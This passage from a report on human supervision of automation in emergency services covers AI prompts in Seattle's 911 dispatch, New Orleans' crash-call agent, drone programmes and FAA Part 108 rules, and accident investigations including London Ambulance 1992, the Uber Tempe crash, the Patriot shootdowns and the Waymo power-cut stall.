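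The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wanted the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that the nurses order. That would reveal some of the harm from mistaken transfers, whether the software or the dispatcher made the mistake. But Scoggins said that AMR would have to agree, and the company had signed a new five-year contract the year before. The city had given up this information in 2022, before the live prompts began.

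#### The 2019 memo and the 2026 assessment

In November 2026, FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a 2019 memo had warned of possible bias in the AI based on accents, disabilities and race. The department started using the software on live medical calls before anyone had addressed the warning. Experts called on the city to suspend the system until a public evaluation was complete.

Scoggins told the council that the software's prompts could depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. Someone who speaks haltingly in a second language, or whose disability affects their speech, may give misleading cues on all three. The dispatcher may misread these cues too, so an evaluation would need to compare both prompts and outcomes across groups of callers.

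In August 2026, the city published the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which covers a different Corti product, Corti Assistant. This app transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. The department planned to pilot it for at least six months. Paramedics tell patients about the app before switching it on, and patients can refuse. The paramedic then corrects the transcript, checks the medical details that a language model extracts from it, and pastes them into the patient's record by hand.

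Callers to 911 had much less protection, because nobody told them that AI was analysing their calls and the city had not assessed the dispatch prompts under its surveillance ordinance. The European Union, by contrast, classes software that triages emergency calls as high-risk. Paramedics supervising the note-taking app also have a better chance of catching errors, because they have examined the patient and written separate notes, which the assessment treats as the reliable record. This protection could weaken if paramedics came to trust the transcript and wrote fewer notes of their own.

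### New Orleans and the crash calls

New Orleans uses AI for a much narrower task, but the software there speaks directly to callers. A single car crash can prompt hundreds of people to call 911. Because call-takers cannot tell who is waiting, somebody calling about a heart attack may wait behind all of them. Carbyne and the local 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District, designed an AI agent to pick out repeat calls about the same incident.

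The agency set out the rules in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The agent answers only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. It asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a human operator. The agent tells callers who say "yes" that responders know about the crash. It asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells them they can hang up if not.

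An earlier newspaper article, which Government Technology republished as *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, reports that anybody who calls from within 200 metres of a live crash goes straight to the agent, with no condition that all the operators are busy. The difference matters because the agent speaks to people who would otherwise be waiting when every operator is busy, but delays callers who could have spoken to a human at once when an operator is free. The agency's account is more detailed and more recent, but is also a defence against bad publicity.

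In August 2026, a Shreveport Times headline said that New Orleans would use AI instead of a human to answer 911 calls, and several national outlets repeated the story. The newspaper later corrected it, as Axios reported in *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*.

As a safeguard, the agent is designed to transfer the call to a person if there is confusion or an unexpected answer, which is the opposite of a countdown veto. A needless transfer does little harm because the caller returns to the queue, although the wait may continue if the operators are still busy.

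A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. Somebody who has just seen a second crash on the same street might assume the agent is asking about the crash they saw, say "yes" and hang up. No call-taker is listening at that point, so only the caller, who is untrained and may be frightened, can correct the software. The agency keeps a recording and says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool, but its statement gives no error rate. The relevant figure would be how many callers said "yes" and hung up when they were calling about something else.

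#### Twenty seconds on Bourbon Street

In January 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. The AI agent answered the first two 911 calls about the attack before passing them to a human, and for roughly 20 seconds the system listed the attack as a hit-and-run crash. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, gave this account in the article that Government Technology republished.

Fasold's account is hard to reconcile with the agency's rules. The first calls about a new event should go to a person, unless somebody has already reported a crash nearby and every operator is busy. Both conditions could have been met on a crowded New Year's night. A police officer may also have reported the event by radio as a crash before anybody telephoned, or the agent's rules may have been broader at the time. It is unclear from the account which of these happened, or whether the agent or a person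 chose the hit-and-run label.

The delay was short, and the agent handed over the calls. A human call-taker who heard that a truck had hit people and driven on might well have chosen the same label, so the case is poor evidence that the AI did worse than a person would have.

Fasold has given an assurance that the agency will never use the agent for real emergencies, but the agency cannot fully guarantee this. The system decides whether to use the agent before the caller has spoken, based on the caller's location and the state of the queue, neither of which shows what the call is about. The agency can restrict the agent to dismissing repeat reports of crashes, but it cannot ensure that only people reporting crashes will reach the agent.

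#### What the agency gains

Fasold estimates that the agent saves call-takers at least two hours a day, only a quarter of one eight-hour shift in an agency about 40 percent short of full staffing. But under the agency's rules, it saves that time when all the operators are busy, and two hours then help more than two hours spread over a quiet night. A good measure of the benefit would be how much sooner other callers reach a human during a surge.

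Handing this work to AI also seems to carry little risk of deskilling, because call-takers get hardly any triage practice from telling the fortieth caller that an ambulance is already on its way. The main loss would be information, for example if only the fortieth caller had noticed a child trapped in the back seat. The invitation to stay on the line is meant to catch such cases, but it relies on callers recognising that they know something new.

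The agency is also preparing an AI agent for 311, the city's non-emergency line. About half of 311 calls are only requests for information. Fasold told Axios that a mistake there would be an inconvenience, whereas on 911 "someone could die". The distinction is sensible for most calls, provided that the 311 agent can recognise the occasional caller who dials it by mistake in an emergency.

### Resistance and acceptance among staff

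In October 2026, the union for workers at the 911 centre in Onondaga County, New York, sued to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls. *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (Moss, 2026) reported the filing on 13 October, when the case had just begun. A lawsuit at that stage is evidence only of a dispute. The union has members' jobs to protect as well as callers' safety, and the two interests may not always coincide.

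Professionals elsewhere seem most willing to hand over the kind of calls in dispute. Respondents to the December 2026 survey said that AI should start with routine tasks, including transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. They also broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public-safety workers. They may be right about their jobs, but AI could still take over some of their tasks.

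Operators in emergency services and utilities may be more comfortable with new technology than those who manage shipping. Operators who enjoy technology tend to welcome tools that take over well-defined tasks and leave them the harder decisions, while others resist anything that disrupts how they work. Many also value their independence.

None of these attitudes reliably produces good supervision. An enthusiast may stop checking the software, and a sceptic may reject advice that would have saved somebody. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their automated aid and still followed its wrong instructions. Managers will therefore learn more about how well dispatchers supervise their software by watching them handle a wrong prompt than by asking whether they trust the software.

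April Heinze, a NENA vice president, told the Independent Tribune that people who report an emergency want to talk to another person and should hear a reassuring, competent voice. That is a reason to keep human call-takers even if software became better at triage, though software could set the priority while a person comforted the caller.

### How the records bear on the three claims

These records provide little evidence about whether humans supervise badly today. The rise in Seattle's transfers suggests that prompts influence dispatchers, but good advice would also influence a good supervisor. To test whether dispatchers catch bad advice, the department could add wrong prompts to recordings of old calls with known outcomes and count how many bad transfers the dispatchers stop.

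There is even less evidence on whether dispatchers' ability declines over time. Corti's reviews of calls from before December 2023 might provide part of a baseline, but they checked whether dispatchers asked the right questions, not whether they judged urgency correctly. The department would also need recent calls without prompts, which it could get by hiding the prompts at random, as in the Swedish study.

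The claim that institutions gradually remove the human's role has the most support. Seattle's software at first reviewed completed calls but now influences live ones, and the medical director wants to extend it to more urgent calls, although the department has not yet published any results for patients. The 911 agencies for Washington's Snohomish and Kitsap counties recently put AI agents on their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also uses an AI "co-pilot" for emergency calls. Kevin De Liban, an advocate for low-income people affected by AI, told the Seattle Times that tight budgets could eventually leave callers talking to an AI voice instead of a person.

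Emergency call centres that adopt AI do not inevitably give it more control. Dispatchers in Seattle still hear every medical call and decide where to send it. The New Orleans agency says its AI agent still does only one job on 911 after about three years, even though the agency is severely understaffed and its director is proud of the technology.

Expansion of the AI's role would also be easier to notice in New Orleans than in Seattle. The New Orleans agency has published its conditions for using the agent, so a council member or reporter can ask whether the radius is still 200 metres and whether the agent still waits until every operator is busy. Seattle's prompts depend on how a model classifies what callers say and how they say it. If Corti or the department adjusted the software to suggest the nurse line more readily, dispatchers would see slightly more of the same prompts, and callers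 would see no change.

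## Drones in police, fire and rescue work

Drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programmes are meant to get a camera to an emergency quickly. In Redmond, Washington, police drones can reach any part of the city within 90 seconds, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Why police drones are flying in Seattle despite surveillance policy*. Software increasingly flies the drones, but the person in charge still has to supervise the flight and interpret the video.

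### From the call to the decision about crews

The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Surveillance Impact Report* is a draft proposal for two or three drones. Under the proposal, a dispatcher, who is also a firefighter, checks that the type of incident is on an approved list. The dispatcher then copies the coordinates from the dispatch system into the website of the drone's maker, probably the Seattle company BRINC, and launches the drone from a fire-station roof. The drone flies to the incident with its camera pointed at the horizon. When it arrives, the camera tilts down and streams live video to the dispatcher and a few senior officers.

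| Step | Who decides in Seattle's draft | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Dispatch staff establish what has happened and where | Nothing new under the drone proposal |
| Launch | A dispatcher checks the incident type and launches | Nothing at first; later, the dispatch system may send the coordinates |
| Flight | The pilot in command has final authority over safety | Flies to the coordinates within programmed limits |
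| Video | The dispatcher and chiefs interpret it | Streams the pictures, with no facial recognition |
| Crews | The chief in charge of the incident | Nothing |

Sending the coordinates automatically would save time and prevent typing errors, but the dispatcher would lose a chance to notice that the location is on the wrong side of the city.

Other agencies want the video for similar reasons. Bellevue, near Seattle, approved a one-year police drone trial in September 2026. KIRO 7's *Bellevue expands use of drones for city’s first responders* (2026) reports that the drones will help responders determine what resources they need. Flagstaff, Arizona, is considering three drones that could locate smoke, assess crashes and medical emergencies, and inform dispatchers before crews arrive, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city officials consider drones as first responders for fire, police calls*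 (2026).

Using video to send more help is fairly safe, since the worst result is usually a wasted journey. Using it to hold crews back is riskier, because the operator may have missed something. Suppose that somebody really is in the water in 80 of every 100 calls about a swimmer in trouble, and that an operator watching one drone spots 90 percent of them. The operator sees 72 swimmers and misses 8. Adding the 20 calls with nobody in the water, the operator sees nobody in 28 calls, so the chance that someone is in the water when the operator sees nobody is 8 in 28, or 29 percent. If the operator is watching several drones and spots only 70 percent, the chance rises to 24 in 44, or 55 percent.

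These figures are invented, but any service that cancels crews based on video needs to know its own figures. Without a measured miss rate, a dispatcher cannot tell how much to trust a video that shows no sign of an incident.

### More than a thousand agencies with permission

American drone operators normally have to keep their aircraft in sight. A public safety agency needs a waiver from the FAA to fly one across a city from a desk. The FAA introduced a faster waiver process in April 2025, and over 1,000 agencies had received waivers under it by February 2026, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). The FAA had granted 976 in the previous seven years, so the pace rose from about a dozen a month to more than 100.

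The article is by Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes much police surveillance, but its count comes from records that the FAA released. The count measures permission rather than activity, because some agencies with waivers have not launched a programme. It also does not show how many drones each operator watches.

Lipton describes a shift from aircraft that people fly to aircraft that fly themselves. The FAA used to require a person to steer a police drone to the scene by hand. Drone programmes increasingly use AI to automate flights from launchpads around a city, and one operator can "fly" several drones at once.

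Agencies often justify the drones by pointing to armed suspects and serious crashes. Techdirt cites an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, which found that many flights responded to low-risk calls, such as complaints about loud music. These flights give operators more time with the system, but nothing goes wrong on most of them, which can make operators complacent.

Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, argues that more reliable, autonomous and specialised aircraft could let agencies expand without adding one operator for every drone (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*). Autonomy could plausibly reduce the work of flying, but Cummings and Mitchell's simulations suggest that it does less to help one person keep track of several drones. Skydio also earns more if agencies can buy drones without hiring people to watch them.

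### Part 108 and the flight coordinator

The waivers are exceptions to rules written for drones that stay within the operator's sight. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed standing rules, known as Part 108, that would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. They would cover deliveries, farming, surveying and "civic interest" work, which includes public safety.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two new positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of a drone operation and for ensuring that its staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when safety requires it. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. The agency would consider proposals to fly several drones at once on a case-by-case basis, and its summary gives no maximum number of drones per coordinator.

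DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA arguing that a pilot's certificate does not suit the kind of operation the agency has in mind. The pilot of a crewed aircraft controls it from the flight deck, but as drones become more autonomous, the pilot's role changes. DroneXL's presenter takes this to mean that the person supervising the flight will have little or no involvement in it.

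Dropping the certificate would change less than it seems for some emergency services. According to Seattle's draft policy, operators who fly public safety missions as "public aircraft" under existing rules already do not need the usual remote pilot's certificate, although they must meet other FAA requirements.

#### Whether a person could still take over

According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, the proposed rule would have flight coordinators issue high-level commands through the automation rather than control the aircraft directly. Many operators objected to these simplified controls, arguing that they remove human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots.

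How much losing manual control matters depends on what goes wrong. A drone has nobody on board and can often hover or land, so a stop button may deal with many problems as well as a control stick would. Steering also takes practice, and a coordinator who has not done it for a year might make things worse. When the drone is out of the operator's sight, steering it may depend on the same camera and radio link that have just failed.

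The objection is stronger when the automation is mistaken. If a drone has miscalculated its position, a command to return home may send it in the wrong direction, because the same faulty software carries out the command. A pilot with direct control and a working camera could steer by the video. The FAA could allow simplified controls for ordinary flights and still require a way to land the drone that does not depend on its navigation software.

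CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that the proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in certain busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a coordinator might have neither a view of the sky nor a warning on the screen when a crop-spraying plane without a transmitter approaches. Authority to intervene would not help in that case, because the coordinator would not know the plane was there.

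#### The case for the change

CSIS supports the basic idea of Part 108 and gives the example of Hurricane Helene, which cut off communities in western North Carolina in September 2024. Drones helped responders find survivors and passable roads. But the requirement to keep drones in sight hampered many of the most valuable flights, such as surveys of long stretches of flooded highway. An agency with standing permission could start such flights at once.

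CSIS also thinks that moving responsibility from the pilot to the organisation better reflects how companies run drone programmes. This has an advantage for supervision because the organisation decides how many drones one person watches, how long the shift lasts and how much practice to fund. A certified pilot in an understaffed control room cannot change any of these, so it would be unfair to hold that pilot alone responsible for the consequences.

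The disadvantage is that the FAA would lose a direct check on each person's knowledge and would have to trust the employer's training. Inspections would then matter more, but CSIS doubts that the agency is ready for them. CSIS warns that routine flights without enough inspectors, maintenance standards or enforcement powers could undermine public confidence. The FAA's difficulty in tracking how often airline pilots fly by hand is another reason to doubt its readiness.

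DLA Piper reports complaints that the safety-management and approval requirements would burden public safety agencies with few resources. A small department that cannot write its own manuals or run its own training may buy both from its drone supplier.

#### No final rule yet

Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had still not issued a final rule as of 3 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July. The law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue the rule, but the agency has already missed one deadline, publishing the proposal almost a year late.

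Nobody outside the government knows whether the final version will permit manual control or limit the number of drones per coordinator. When the FAA reopened public comments in January 2026, it asked about right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another. Both are important for preventing collisions, but the FAA did not ask about the coordinator's job.

### Seattle's proposed limits

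An agency can set stricter limits than the FAA does. The Seattle Fire Department's draft, dated 30 June 2026, restricts the drones to listed emergencies, such as building fires, brush fires, water rescues and hazardous-material leaks. These emergencies make up about 1 percent of the department's calls. The department would need the city council's approval to acquire the drones.

The department would not record video. Only trained dispatchers and the holders of seven senior posts could watch it live, and police, other city departments and outside agencies would have no access. Staff would have to consider whether a less intrusive method would work just as well, and each drone would be inspected daily.

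The draft also assigns supervision to particular posts, so a council member would know whom to ask if the department broke a rule. The captain of the dispatch centre is responsible for compliance with FAA rules, the chief of training for privacy training, and the public disclosure officer for checking each quarter that the manufacturer has stored no video. The fire chief enforces the policy.

The city's surveillance ordinance requires this review for the drones, but the city did not apply it to the department's medical-call prompts. The ordinance seems to cover camera drones more readily than software that influences a dispatcher's decision.

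Most of the limits concern privacy, however, and do less to ensure that someone supervises the drone well. The draft limits each pilot to one drone at a time unless the FAA authorises more. It requires a new review if the drones' features or uses change "beyond emergency response", but a move to three drones per pilot might not count as such a change, so the city could lose the one-drone limit without another council vote. The draft also does not require dispatchers to be free of other dispatch work while flying a drone.

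The ban on recording protects privacy but makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If a dispatcher overlooked a swimmer at the edge of the picture, nobody could replay the video to find out. The department plans to check accuracy during the incident, when staff may notice that the pictures do not match conditions on the ground. This would work at a building fire with crews on every side, but much less well if no crew was sent because the picture looked empty. Dispatchers could instead write down what they saw and decided, which would keep a record of their judgement without storing anyone's image.

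Dispatchers could also get little practice. The department responded to about 1,015 brush fires, building fires, water rescues and hazardous-material calls in 2025. If a drone flew to each call and twenty dispatchers shared the flights equally, each would launch a drone about once a week and would hardly ever handle a failure. The draft requires operators to keep up their flight hours, but an hour in which the drone flies itself gives little practice at taking over.

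The likely supplier would be heavily involved in the preparations. From the second year, the city would pay $60,000 a year for each drone, which would cover training for all operators and help with policies and FAA approval. Relying on the maker is sensible up to a point because it knows its own aircraft best, but it has little commercial reason to teach operators to distrust them.

BRINC is also the source of the department's figure that drones used by BRINC's customers arrive before any vehicle 88 percent of the time. Speed is a benefit, and the department cites a European trial of 50 search missions in which teams with drones found a missing person 3.18 minutes faster than teams without them. The department does not report how often each group failed to find the person, which a dispatcher would need to know before calling off a search.

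### What emergency crews want from a fleet

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers in Denmark, draws on earlier work in which Danish and Spanish emergency services helped design and evaluate prototypes for search and rescue and for firefighting. The researchers also worked with security staff at a power plant. The paper gives no number of participants and reports no measurements of how well anyone supervised. It is useful evidence of what professionals who would use such systems say they want, as interpreted by the researchers.

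The crews wanted drones that could work without constant attention, with controls that were easy to learn and fit local protocols. They also resisted systems whose behaviour they could not explain, constrain or override. These wishes conflict, because a crew that rarely has to attend to the drones will find it harder to judge when to override them.

Merritt and colleagues turn these wishes into more specific requirements:

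- *See:* what the system intends to do, what evidence it has, how uncertain it is and, afterwards, what it did.
- *Authorise:* high-stakes actions, before the system carries them out.
- *Override:* the plan for the whole fleet, or the movements of a single drone, at any point in the mission.

The prototype uses five language-model programs. If an operator says, "Move drone 5 to the main building," one program interprets the request and passes parts of the task to the others. Another finds the building on a map, and a third prepares the movement. The operator then sees a preview and must approve it before the drone moves. A fourth program handles scheduled tasks, and the fifth writes a summary of what happened.

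Ordinary software does the calculations and sends the flight commands, so the language models can use only the manoeuvres that the software offers. This limits the kinds of mistake an operator has to look for. But an allowed command can still send a drone to the wrong place, and the preview helps only if the operator compares it with the real situation.

The summaries pose a less obvious risk because the system stores them and uses them to interpret later instructions, such as "Now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone". If a summary names the wrong drone and the operator does not notice, the next instruction could move the wrong aircraft. The operator has a second chance to catch the error in the preview, if they read it carefully.

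Requiring approval for every movement also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that operators who get frequent requests can start approving them automatically. Merritt and colleagues hope that one operator will eventually supervise a whole fleet while the drones handle routine progress themselves. Somebody will first have to decide which movements are routine enough to skip approval. A short flight over a field may qualify, but the same flight over a crew working under power lines probably does not.

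Alerts are only a partial solution. Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but narrow people's attention, so they lose track of the wider scene. An operator looking at a flashing battery warning for one drone may miss a person waving at another drone's camera. The researchers therefore want future evaluations to measure situational awareness and coordination burden as well as mission success.

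### Swarms, organisations and law

Drones in a swarm coordinate by following fairly simple local rules, and the operator supervises the group. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines such swarms in disaster response for STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that develops them for first responders and the armed forces. The November 2026 report reviews literature from philosophy, ethics and disaster studies that Longo selected for its relevance. It contains no experiment, so its claims about how control weakens are arguments that still need testing.

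Longo argues that human control often fails between three levels: the operator's screen, the organisation around it, and the laws and public assumptions about what a crisis is. Each level can look sound by itself. A law may require human control, a fire service may respond with a rule that an operator must confirm each action, and a designer may reduce that rule to a checkbox. The operator remains formally responsible but may have no practical chance to question the system. Seattle's rule that a dispatcher must verify the incident type before launching a drone could fail in the same way if verification became one more click during a busy shift.

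The interface also influences the organisation. If it gives priority to certain alerts, staff get used to working in that order, and the service may later write the order into its procedures and training. An early design choice can then affect what people notice for years, even after everyone has forgotten it was a choice.

STEADFAST also studies systems that estimate an operator's mental workload, for example from brain activity, and hand tasks to software when the workload is high. This could help an overwhelmed operator, but it would take tasks away at the busiest moments, when it is hardest to keep track of what the software is doing, and might leave the operator less able to take them back.

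Longo warns that when something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. Moving legal responsibility to the organisation, as Part 108 proposes, might reduce that tendency. But it would not help much if internal investigators still concluded that the coordinator should have pressed "stop".

Longo's concern about visibility is particularly relevant to rescue. Drones find some people more easily than others, and a service that relies on them may come to treat the people it can see as the ones who need help. After an earthquake, drone video would show survivors waving from a roof but not people trapped in a basement. Even a good operator who knows this can easily forget it while watching a screen full of survivors.

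### The missing records

No US agency is known to publish how often its drone operators intervene, how often they miss something important on the video, or how well they take over when the automation fails. Without intervention rates, a city cannot tell whether supervision prevents accidents or the flights would have been safe anyway. The rate of missed observations matters to every decision to hold back a crew, and takeover performance would show whether one person supervising several drones is an effective backup. Seattle's draft does not require any of these figures, and the department has not yet filled in the measures it would report in its annual equity assessments.

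The proposed Part 108 would give the FAA new data. Operators would report each drone's flight hours, along with unplanned landings, lost control or communication, failures of automated data services and damage above $500. The agency could then calculate how often aircraft fail per hour of flight. But the reports might not show that a coordinator spotted and corrected a problem before it caused a reportable event, and they would not show that a coordinator overlooked a body in a river during a flight with no technical faults.

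The flight records that operators would have to keep are more promising. They include the time and duration of each flight and the name of the person assigned to it, so an investigator could work out how many drones one coordinator was watching at any moment. Comparing those numbers with the reported failures would be a first test on real flights of the makers' claim that agencies can safely add drones faster than they add operators. It would not show what coordinators missed unless agencies also compared the coordinators' decisions with what crews later found on the ground.

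## Accident investigations where a human was meant to supervise

When supervision of an automated system fails badly enough, investigators reconstruct what the supervisor could see, how long they had to act and what their employer had taught them to expect, which routine records rarely show. The oldest case is also the most similar to current plans for emergency call centres.

### London's ambulance dispatch, 1992

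At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began relying on a computer to choose ambulances for the whole city. The software looked for the nearest free vehicle, using location signals from the ambulances and buttons that crews pressed to report their status. It used no machine learning. The official *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) found that neither the software nor its users were ready.

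Staff had already used the software semi-manually for months. In each of London's three divisions, an "allocator" worked beside a radio operator and a dispatcher, with a paper copy of every call. If the computer showed a vehicle in the wrong place, they could correct the record or override the computer's choice of vehicle. On 26 October, managers took away the paper copies, separated the allocators from the radio operators and merged the divisions. They told staff to use only the vehicles the computer proposed and to keep voice contact with crews to a minimum.

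The software needed near-perfect information, which it did not get. Radio signals failed in black spots, and crews sometimes missed a button or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Early in the morning, staff could cope with the errors. As calls increased, each error made others more likely:

- The computer sent the wrong ambulance, or several to one incident, which left fewer for the next caller.
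- It then had to search further away for a free vehicle, which took more computing time and slowed the whole system.
- Discrepancies generated warning messages. Unresolved warnings generated more warnings, and older ones scrolled off the top of the screen.
- Callers whose ambulance had not arrived rang again, and the average time to answer the phone peaked at about ten minutes.
- Frustrated crews may have pressed more buttons in the wrong order, giving the computer more false information.

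At one point, somebody cleared the queue of warnings to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. The service carried fewer patients than October's daily average on both 26 and 27 October, so unusual demand does not explain the collapse. The inquiry concluded that the computer had worked as its designers intended on those days, with no technical failure, but that the design was fatally flawed.

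On the afternoon of 27 October, the service returned to semi-manual operation, which worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system froze. A programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out a vehicle. The backup server did not take over, and nobody had tested whether it would in the semi-manual arrangement. Staff checked the voice tapes to make sure they had not lost any calls, then dispatched ambulances using paper, radio and telephone.

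This total breakdown caused much less disruption than the earlier days when the computer was running. The quiet night helped, but staff also knew at once that the computer had failed and could fall back on a manual method.

The inquiry found no relevant change to the software in the weeks before 26 October. The same poor software was usable while staff could correct it, failed within a day when they could not, and became usable again when they regained that ability. Few accidents offer such a good comparison of a system with and without human correction, but managers also changed several other things on the morning of the 26th and added call-takers afterwards, which may have affected the results.

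The chairman of the ambulance board resigned, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. The inquiry recommended introducing any new system in steps, with fully tested backups, and thought a complete system might take four years. It also asked the media to correct stories about patients' deaths, because no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. Hansard (1994) records a further £14.8 million invested in the service for 1994–95. The service's dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes the service's contingency plans as comprehensive and multi-layered.

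### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

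The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to act. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

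The operator had an unobstructed view of the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but the data showed no such activity.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both companies thought the two systems were incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest a backup that didn't depend on human attention could well have saved her.

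Uber had previously put two operators in each car. The tablet made monitoring simpler, but removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and left nobody in the car to object if that operator used a phone. A camera filmed the operator, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings and could not document how often it did. The operator in this crash had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Unless a manager watched the video, an operator who ignored the road could have as good a record as an attentive one.

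The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. In the laboratory, complacency developed over about 20 minutes of watching reliable automation. But the operator was already streaming a show when this trip began, so the distraction looks more like a habit, or plain rule-breaking, than a gradual loss of attention. Rest breaks would do little to prevent that, but a second operator or a manager who watched the recordings of operators might have stopped it.

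The NTSB also held that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber later brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during self-driving. The NTSB recommended that Arizona let companies test only after they had explained how they would manage inattentive operators. It criticised the state for not having developed such a process since the crash.

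### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots cover lower and more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the automatic mode unsuitable for ordinary air threats. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to take part in every step, and the Army came to rely on the mode after using it against them in 1991.

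The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode.

The F-18 was shot down after an order meant only as a precaution. Electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic-missile track on the radar, and the tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In automatic mode, this removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, did not find one and locked on to the F-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

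The tactical director did not realise, or did not remember, what the order would do, so more time to veto might not have helped. The same mistake could happen with dispatch software. A supervisor might pause automatic dispatch after an error and later switch it back on to inspect the queue, without realising that this would immediately send out every waiting ambulance.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also found serious problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. Hawley blames the Army for reducing crews' training and experience after 1991 and for emphasizing drills over critical thinking. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the general who requested Hawley's review had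 complained of "unwarranted trust in automation".

Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, and so had unusual expertise and a stake in being right. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on how the armed forces buy and develop software. The two explanations are compatible, since Hawley also criticises a development process that fixes the requirements at the start and is hard to reverse.

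After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews often cannot get permission in time to intercept a ballistic missile, so this largely removed the batteries from the war. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews how to question the system's identifications. But as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

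### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut, 2025

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker does not take control of the car.

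Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed answers. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5:55. It also reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more when the car could not proceed without outside help, though not all of these stops involved dark signals. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself.

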